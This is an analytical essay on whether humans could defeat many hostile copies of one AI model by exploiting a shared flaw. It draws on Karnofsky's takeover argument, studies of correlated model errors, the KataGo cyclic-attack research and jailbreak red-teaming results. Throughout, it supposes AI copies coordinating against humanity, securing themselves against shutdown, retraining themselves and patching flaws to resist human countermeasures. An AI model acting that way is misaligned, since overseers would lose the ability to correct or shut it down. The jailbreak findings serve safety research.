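# The race between human discovery of a shared AI flaw and the AI copies' repair of it

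## What the race is and what each side must do

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Whoever holds the weights can run copies of the model on as many computers as they can pay for. Because every copy has the same weights, they all have much the same abilities and weaknesses. If many copies of one model turned against humanity, people who found a single flaw in it could in principle use that flaw against all of them. People would be racing to use the flaw, while the copies raced to notice the attack and repair the flaw, or get around it, before the damage spread.

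No such race has taken place, so all the evidence is by analogy. Go programs, chatbots, ordinary software and AI agents that repair code each illustrate part of the race.

### An army of copies

The question matters because of an argument that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AIs with roughly the skills of a capable person working remotely from a computer. If they win, it is because there are so many of them. His argument doesn't assume the kind of superintelligence that Nick Bostrom and other earlier writers had worried about, which out-thinks humanity and invents weapons nobody can counter.

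The number comes from comparing the computing power needed to train a model with the computing power needed to run it. Drawing on a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposed that training the first human-level system would take about 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy would take about 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training would therefore be enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats the number as a starting point, since copies that do paid work could rent more hardware.

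The inputs are rough estimates. If a copy took ten times as much computing power to run, as in Cotra's central estimate, the computing power used for training would support 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using her central figures throughout would make the total larger, but at a later date. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and considers only whether they would succeed. In response to the objection that people could switch off the servers, he says that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to secure itself against shutdown.

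His set-up has a weakness that a human army of the same size would not have. He assumes that human-level AI first arrives as a single system, so the hundreds of millions of AIs are all copies of it.

### Do identical copies fail identically?

Security researchers have studied a version of this problem in ordinary computers. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the result to a farm that grows one crop. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves), had moved so fast because the software on the next computer was highly predictable. The paper distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy protects against random faults, because another machine takes over when one breaks. It does very little against an attack that can reach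 every machine through the same hole. Defending against that requires diversity, meaning machines of different kinds. The paper's publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft but maintained that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The point about redundancy doesn't depend on which company was dominant.

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies provide this sort of redundancy. They would be very hard to defeat one at a time, but if one input fools every copy, fooling them all may not be much harder than fooling one.

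Uniformity also helps the defender, because a patch that works on one copy should work on the rest. A few days after the monoculture report came out, Weimer (2003), in *Re: CyberInsecurity*, a post to a security mailing list, objected that companies would do better to put adequate resources into managing a uniform environment. He wrote that most companies with such an environment deployed no countermeasures, although many were available against the recent worms. If he was right, some of the harm attributed to monoculture came from neglect. Capable AI copies with good reason to maintain their own defences might not neglect them.

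For language models there are now measurements of how alike copies fail. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another on questions from a test of common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred on the same questions. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

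N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent ones. As N grows, the formula levels off at 1/ρ, so 300 million copies would also be worth about 1.4. The experiment found the same plateau in markets of up to 40. The formula measures the value of extra opinions, not of labour, since 300 million copies can still do 300 million jobs. But it suggests that a copy gains little protection when other copies check its work.

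A correlation of 0.70 still leaves room for copies to differ. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with hardly any loss of accuracy. Assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. So copies with the same weights don't necessarily fail in the same way at the same moment, especially when each has its own instructions and recent history. These results come from ordinary test questions, though. Someone looking for an exploit, meaning an input or program that reliably makes use of a flaw, keeps only the inputs that work on nearly every copy. Copies therefore probably fail more alike under a chosen attack than on test questions.

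It seems the copies could only partly escape the flaw by handing their work to a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had guessed at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

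How much of this is real is disputed. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same leaderboards, adjusting for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they also showed that this adjustment can hide real correlation. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated because their shared mistakes were attributed to hard questions. The correlation returned when other companies' models were included. Whether shared mistakes come from related models or hard questions matters a good deal to copies choosing a replacement, but hardly matters to someone attacking a single model, who wants questions that are hard only for that model.

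Tieman and Markou (2026) offer some guidance on that choice in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts through a compression program to estimate how much underlying structure each pair of models shared, since texts with shared patterns compress better together than apart. They then measured how often the same pairs made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests, allowing for wrong answers that all models are prone to give. The most dissimilar pairs showed about half the excess agreement of the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167). The relationship across all pairs is modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. Switching to a sufficiently different model would therefore remove some flaws and keep others, and a different company's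 name on the model is weak evidence of difference. None of these four studies tested for exploits, so they bear on attacks only indirectly.

### Four kinds of flaw

The word "flaw" covers several things that people would find, and copies would repair, in quite different ways.

- A blind spot in judgement is a type of situation that the model misreads. A Go program might misjudge a certain arrangement of stones, for instance. People exploit it by steering copies into that situation, and nothing in the input need look odd. Removing it generally takes retraining, that is, changing the weights by further training.
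- Some inputs redirect behaviour. As Rescorla (2026) puts it in a report on AI and security, attackers can build inputs that produce specific results of their own choosing. Jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to do what its safeguards should prevent, belong here. A filter in front of the model may stop a known input of this kind while the flaw stays in the weights.
- A planted trigger is a phrase or pattern that somebody has deliberately tied to some behaviour during training. The people who planted it have no search to do. A copy that doesn't know the phrase has little chance of guessing it.
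- Bugs in the surrounding software sit outside the weights, in the program that feeds the model its inputs, the tools it uses or the server it runs on. Copies running on different software may not share them, and an ordinary software fix removes them.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a paper from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests that advanced models will probably still have such flaws. Its researchers knew of no machine-learning system that did anything non-trivial and had withstood a well-resourced attack. They estimated a 20 percent chance that someone would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI that remakes the economy), a 45 percent chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it would never be solved. The last two add up to an 80 percent chance that the first such systems would still be open to attack.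 These are one group's guesses from early 2023, which it described as subjective.

### Finding, weaponizing and delivering an attack

People have to find the flaw, weaponize it and deliver it.

How hard it is for people to find the flaw depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the weights, so they can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output and use this to search for a failure. With gray-box access, they can freely query the model's internal outputs, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With black-box access, they see only its ordinary replies. FAR.AI used the same three labels but defined them slightly more strictly, so that a black-box attacker has only a general idea of how the target works. It noted that human researchers have carried out many successful attacks even with that little knowledge.

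Access also affects secrecy. People who hold the weights can run a private copy on a machine with no network connection and attack it as often as they like without any hostile copy learning of it. People with only black-box access have to practise on the hostile copies themselves, so every experiment may warn them.

Weaponizing a flaw means turning it into a reliable exploit. An input that confuses a private copy one time in fifty is of little use. The exploit has to work on copies that are doing different tasks under different instructions, and get past any filters they have put up.

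To exploit the flaw, humans must get an attack in front of the copies. Hostile copies may well stop reading messages from strangers, but they can't easily stop reading messages from each other, since they need those to coordinate. Karnofsky suggests that they might email one another. Such messages can carry an attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues introduced one doctored image into a network of up to a million AI agents. The image carried instructions that each agent passed on in routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so growing the network from a thousand agents to a million added roughly as many steps as growing it from one to a thousand.

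To matter, the attack then has to disable the copies, mislead them or make them stop, and it has to do this to enough of them at once. Even an exploit that worked on 99 percent of 300 million copies would leave 3 million running, which is more than the number of people in the US armed forces. These unaffected copies would now know about the attack.

How long the flaw disables the copies also matters. FAR.AI counts robustness as solved even if attackers can temporarily divert most of an AI's resources, as long as the harm isn't permanent and the attackers eventually run out of exploits. A population of copies that collapsed for a day and then recovered would meet that standard. People would need to use that day to do something lasting, such as taking physical control of the servers.

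### Detecting, patching and installing

The copies have to detect the attack, devise a patch and install it. They may not be able to start until somebody first uses the exploit. Security engineers call a flaw that attackers use before the software's maintainers know about it a zero-day, and a zero-day gives people a large advantage. People could spend three years finding and testing an exploit on a private copy before the race began, because the race would run from the first hostile use to the last installed patch.

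This advantage has limits. The copies can look for their own weak points before anyone attacks, and they may be good at it. FAR.AI points out that a model working with copies of itself is probably very able to exploit them, because it knows its own vulnerabilities. Retraining the copies for an unrelated reason may also remove the flaw, and people holding a stored exploit may not find out until they try to use it.

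An attack that makes copies crash is easy to detect. One that misleads them is harder to detect, particularly when they rely on one another as checks. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, describes how a single adversarial prompt could lead every agent built on the same model to the same wrong conclusion, with high confidence and without any of them raising an alarm. A monitor that treats agreement as a sign of health would mistake this for success. The institute advises human overseers to be suspicious of unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations, and the copies could adopt the same rule. They could also check their conclusions against those of a different model, subject to the doubts above about how different that model really is.

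A patch here means any change that stops the exploit. The copies might remove the flaw by retraining, or they might work around it by filtering inputs, isolating the affected copies or moving to another model. Workarounds are usually quicker but tend to be narrow. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares current practice to a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch the specific mechanism of an attack and leave many similar routes open. If the copies patched this way, people might need only a variation on the old exploit, which is much less work than a new discovery. A repair can also create new flaws. Geer and colleagues held that this tends to happen in sufficiently complex systems, and they thought Windows was already that complex.

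Installing a repair depends on the update pipeline, meaning the people, machines and permissions through which a changed model or filter reaches the running copies. When a company hosts a model, it keeps the weights, trains the new version and puts it on the servers. The running copies have no role in this unless someone gives them one. Without a role, copies that turned hostile could not retrain themselves, but they could warn each other or stop reading the channel that carried the attack, which might be enough against a crude exploit. The company could send altered weights to every copy through its own pipeline without exploiting a flaw in the model.

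Copies that had their own weights and computers to train on would be in a far stronger position. They could retrain when they chose, and the private copy people had been practising on would then differ from the copies they faced. People would still have the old weights, and exploits found on those might work on the new version, but they would have to test them on live opponents.

When anyone can download a model's weights, anyone can have white-box access to it. No pipeline reaches every copy, so whoever runs each copy has to install the patch. If Weimer's experience of corporate networks is any guide, many human operators would never install it.

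## Go programs: a flaw found in 2022 and the attempts to train it away

Go is a two-player board game that computer programs now play better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a program that plays Go badly but beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in over 97 percent of games. It won because KataGo misjudges some positions. KataGo's developer and the researchers have since tried several times to train this flaw away, and the researchers recorded the resources used for both the attack and the repairs.

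David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and anyone can download its weights. Its neural network takes a board position, suggests next moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. KataGo then searches by playing out possible continuations and running the network on the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move. KataGo learns through self-play. It plays huge numbers of games against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search preferred.

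### The cyclic attack

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent has filled them all, the group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

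In the cyclic attack, the attacker first plays some stones that look wasted in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo builds a large group around them that eventually forms a ring with the attacker's stones inside. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which even an amateur would see, but it plays elsewhere until it has lost the ring and the game. In one game described on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker began the encirclement at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could still have rescued the ring and won by a huge margin.

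Wang, Gleave and colleagues, who discovered the attack, found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Wu offered a likely cause in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, though he called his account an oversimplification. To judge whether a group is safe, the network seems to do something like walking along it in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties several times. This method works on more than 99.9 percent of the data from ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Wang and colleagues found some trace of the problem inside the network when they compared two boards that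 differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in it. The network's internal activity differed strongly in only a few channels of one layer.

### How the researchers found it

Wang and colleagues, who weren't looking for rings, trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose weights never changed. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required gray-box access to the network. A program that always loses learns slowly, so they started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, they switched it to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

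The first weakness found was trivial. When KataGo played without search, the adversary could get it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Finding this trick took 20 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics chip), or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers patched it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then ran the same kind of training against the patched program, which produced the cyclic attack after 2,223 GPU-days.

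The new adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which had learned to exploit a specific flaw in KataGo's play without becoming a good player.

People had found the flaw a year or more before anyone turned it into an attack. When forum member RobertJasiek passed on news of the attack in the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* in early 2023, Wu replied that the weakness had first come to light in about 2020 or 2021. He had tested other programs on ring-shaped groups at that time, and those programs misjudged the groups too. The adversary's training added a reliable way of steering KataGo into a ring. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no player had managed that in the three years since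 KataGo's release.

### From one program to others, and to human players

Wang and colleagues tried their adversary, unchanged, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs, and the adversary was still predicting their replies as if they were KataGo.

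People transferred the attack far better. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and used the method without a computer's help. He won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players reproduced the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Ordinary players worked out the pattern from the adversary's games in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a discussion on another Go forum, and one of them beat a KataGo bot using very little search.

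Discovering the exploit took a large amount of computing power and free access to KataGo's network, but using it afterwards took neither, which is perhaps the most encouraging part of the case for people racing against AI copies. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers could learn an exploit on an open system and then use it against a closed one. The ring was unusually well suited to this because a person can understand it and adapt it during a game. A long, meaningless string of characters would be harder to adapt.

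### KataGo's patches, December 2022 to May 2024

Wu began to patch KataGo in mid-December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This is a mild form of adversarial training, which means retraining a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. As online players found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

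The patch took months to work. Wu told RobertJasiek that the newest network had improved mainly on positions shortly before the capture, and that it would need several more cycles of training before the improvement spread to earlier positions, where KataGo could still avoid the trap. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the latest network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against patched networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but built them slightly differently.

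Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, attacked the December 2023 network, which had received a year of these patches. One new adversary used another kind of ring to win 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, reports that its win rate fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits.

A second adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits without using rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake although its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

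In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training games. At the same search settings as before, the ring adversary won 3 percent of games against the May 2024 network, down from 65 percent, and the gift adversary won none of 200, down from 91 percent. This second patch also took effect faster than the first. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a bigger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

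KataGo's history gives mixed evidence on whether retraining for other reasons removes a flaw by accident. The ring adversary of 2023 beat every network of the same design from March 2023 until Wu added positions from the adversary's games to the training. But in the first study, an early version of the adversary that beat an immature KataGo had little success against mature versions. A stored exploit may therefore last longer if the model has largely finished training.

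### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu kept the attack positions to a tiny share of training so as not to weaken KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues were willing to weaken it more. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. They retrained KataGo until it stopped improving against the adversary, then retrained the adversary until it won most games against the new KataGo or used up its training budget. They repeated this cycle nine times. When they retrained KataGo, 18 percent of its training games were against the adversary.

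KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the ninth and last adversary won 59 percent of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 42 percent at 65,536.

The researchers also trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds, starting from a point in the original adversary's training before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary found its own version of the attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, and its progress had stalled. The nine rounds had made KataGo considerably harder to beat when it searched more, at least for an adversary with that amount of training.

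Some versions of KataGo from the rounds in between looked more robust than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions they were meant to beat, but the ninth adversary later beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. AI copies that tested a patch by attacking it themselves could likewise take a weak attack's failure as evidence that the patch worked.

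The nine rounds of hardening also left the network weaker than the original June 2022 version, which won 66 percent of the games between them with both at 4,096 visits.

### Replacing the network's design

All the programs Wu had tested on rings used convolutional networks, which pass information across the board step by step between neighbouring points. In early 2023 he thought this explained the flaw. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. The program learned from scratch through self-play and reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

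The transformer had the same blind spot. An adversary given further training won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause, but said a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem. Their transformer was weaker than KataGo, so the test gives less evidence about how a transformer of KataGo's strength would do.

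### What attack and repair cost

Tseng and colleagues compared the computing power used to train each adversary with that used to train its target. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it was built from.

| Target | Target's visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, unpatched | 4,096 | original ring | 97% | 10% |
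| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | retrained ring | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | new ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | oblong ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | fresh adversary's ring | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | ninth adversary's ring | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer, January 2024 | 65,536 | retrained ring | 78% | 467% |

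Wang and colleagues had put the computing power used to train the first adversary at 14 percent of KataGo's, a higher share than in the table because their estimate for KataGo was lower. The transformer is the exception in the table because it had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the adversary inherited 2,223 GPU-days from the original. The additional training needed to beat the transformer took less computing power than training the transformer did.

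The oblong ring attack also took little compute because it built on an earlier attack. It needed 293 GPU-days of further training, about 0.7 percent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. A hundred GPUs could do that in about three days if the work divided evenly among them.

Over the nine rounds, the attack phases used 18 times as much computing power as the defence phases. In the first round, KataGo's results against the original adversary stopped improving after 14 GPU-days of retraining, while producing that adversary had taken 2,223. Tseng and colleagues still interpreted their results as favouring the attacker, because each repair dealt with the known attack but left KataGo open to the next variation.

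A lost game of Go does no lasting harm to KataGo, and Wu could take months over a repair. In the race, unless a single attack was enough to give people lasting control of the servers, easy repairs would favour AI copies that could retrain themselves, because people would have to keep making difficult discoveries that worked only briefly.

### Why self-play may hide such flaws

After ruling out the convolutional design, Tseng and colleagues suggested that a likely cause was self-play, in which the same network guides both sides. If that network overrates rings, it has no reason to avoid building them, and it is unlikely to try capturing them because it rates the attempt as hopeless. The mistake goes unexploited, so training doesn't correct it. Self-play does expose weaknesses that are easy to stumble on, so Wang and colleagues expected the remaining ones to be hard to find. Idealized forms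 of self-play have been mathematically proven to converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, since Tseng and colleagues did not train a comparable Go program by another method to see whether it avoided the flaw. One candidate they mention is a method that keeps a varied population of opponents. A lack of experience with rings cannot be the whole problem, because adversarial training gave KataGo many examples and it still failed on variations that look nearly the same to a human player.

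Some evidence suggests that self-play also leaves programs brittle in games other than Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small games, including simplified forms of poker, against an adversary that removed some of their available moves. The agents did not recover with further training, and the attack transferred between agents. This adversary had a power that no Go player has, so the comparison with KataGo is loose.

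If Tseng and colleagues are right, AI copies that tested themselves by competing against one another would tend to miss the flaws they share. They could do better by using the researchers' method of freezing one copy and training a different model solely to beat it. FAR.AI's suggestion that a model would be good at exploiting copies of itself is more convincing if the model searches for flaws in this way. But the nine rounds of training used much the same method, and a newly trained adversary still beat the program.

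### Advantages the attackers had

The adversaries trained under conditions that people fighting hostile AI copies might not have. Most importantly, they could practise without limit against a frozen opponent that never detected their attacks or responded to them. People could do this only with a private copy of the hostile model. For future work, Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the target while an adversary is still learning to beat it.

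For several months, the researchers trained one of their adversaries against KataGo's latest network, switching to each new version as it appeared. The adversary still ended up winning 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version. But those networks were not updated in response to this particular adversary, so it had an easier task than an attacker whose target learned from each attempt.

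More search helped KataGo throughout, and a great deal against some adversaries. AI copies might likewise avoid some mistakes by using more computing power on each decision. Always doing this would be slow and expensive, and doing it only at dangerous moments would require recognizing them. KataGo's confidence was above 99 percent, so its own estimates would not have prompted more search.

The patches may also have reduced the variety of attacks that work. The ring adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had eliminated other variations. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation. Up to May 2024, the amount of training attackers needed showed little sign of this. The adversary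 that beat that month's network had used less training in total than the one that beat the December network, and it won more often.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

These win rates all date from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed a good deal since. Work on its blind spots continued through 2025, but the repairs did not automatically reach every version in use. On KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the developers offer a network that competitive users tuned privately in 2024, but warn that it may lack some later fixes.

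In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published by the website Go Magic in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He credited the extra examples but still considered the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in the other groups involved in the fight, and these features combine in too many ways for training to cover them all. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, but neural networks seem to need examples of most of the combinations. Wu therefore expects that some unusual, sufficiently large ring will still defeat KataGo.

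KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its training log, the first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026, with networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and self-play began to switch over in late August. A single operator that controls the servers can install a new network quickly. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses players' games, told customers in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it had moved its servers to the strongest new network about a week after the release.

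The new networks are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, and their project has spent years adding ring positions to its training, so they may well resist the old attacks. But the win rates from 2022 to 2024 don't measure how they would do against a newly trained adversary, and the earlier transformer's failure is a reason not to rely on the change of design alone.

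## Language models: how long jailbreaks take to find and to fix

KataGo had one main developer and a few determined attackers. Chatbots have had many more of both, so they provide better evidence of how quickly people find flaws in an AI model and how quickly others repair them. Developers train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and add filters that catch some of what the training misses. A universal jailbreak gets past both the training and the filters on most harmful requests of a given kind without being redesigned for each one, which makes it the nearest equivalent to a reliable exploit.

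### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks companies' models to test their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the first system and over 7 hours on the second. Part of this fortyfold increase arose because the expert only had to find and apply an already public attack for the first system, but needed a new one for the second.

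The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), said that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

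More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defences. If that holds for hostile copies, their intelligence would not protect them by itself, though it might help them build defences.

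In 2026 the institute was still breaking new models within hours. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to a May article in The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder also reported that a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours and worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step tasks. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next release, reported that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing so far, often within hours. These figures are for hacking and the earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so they don't form a single trend.

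An outsider would probably have needed longer. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors the chatbot, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see immediately how the filters classified each attempt. For earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI had also supplied versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and had switched off individual protections so that the testers could study the rest. People with the weights of a hostile model could study it piece by piece in much the same way, but they would not automatically have any filters that the copies had built around themselves.

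### What it costs to break a model

Expert hours are hard to compare between teams, so FAR.AI measured cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and tried 1,000 random combinations on models from four companies. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosives, and hacking. The team included Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who had worked on the cyclic attack against KataGo.

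FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, found at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. For hacking alone, the average for Grok was $24. It reports none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

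Expertise made a large difference, but only against the weak models. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, and again none worked on the other two. The expert's attacks did best in the same areas as the random ones. Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise had made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search was already exposing. The counts are probably too low, because the automated judges missed 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample.

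The two models that withstood FAR.AI's test faced a limited attacker, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost too much to run at that scale. GPT-5.6 passed this test in the week of 13 July, but the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release on 9 July. Good safeguards had raised the cost of a jailbreak more than a hundredfold for someone recombining public tricks, but a skilled team with inside access still needed only hours to find one. People fighting hostile AI copies would presumably use such a team.

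Even so, the results are better than some specialists expected. Gleave had until recently been fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

### Attacks that AI finds by itself

Software can now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. The New York Times watched British testers use an algorithm that sent a chatbot thousands of prompts until the chatbot gave instructions it had at first refused to give.

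Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, replaced the human expert with an AI model that had no safeguards and ran on local computers. This model attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. Five other AI models judged the replies, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of them agreed. Fixed templates, which disguise every request in the same ways, succeeded in 0.17 percent of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Claude Fable 5. When the attacker could adapt its wording to the target's replies, it succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent of requests to Fable 5.

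Most of the adaptive attacks that worked did so within the first step or two, so a short search would find most of what this method can find. But each success was against a single request, and the study didn't test whether the same wording would work on others. An attacker would still have to turn such a success into a reliable attack.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched directly for universal jailbreaks on a far larger scale, using over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search. That was about 13 times as many hours as the cyclic attack on KataGo had taken, and the chips were faster. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it found on a set of hacking tasks. With the filters' blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, and the same model without the jailbreak solved 83.6 percent. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10 percent, and after further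 repairs it solved none.

After all this computation, people at the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks within hours. A large automated search can evidently miss flaws that a small expert team finds quickly. Similarly, some of the adversaries trained against KataGo missed flaws that a later one found.

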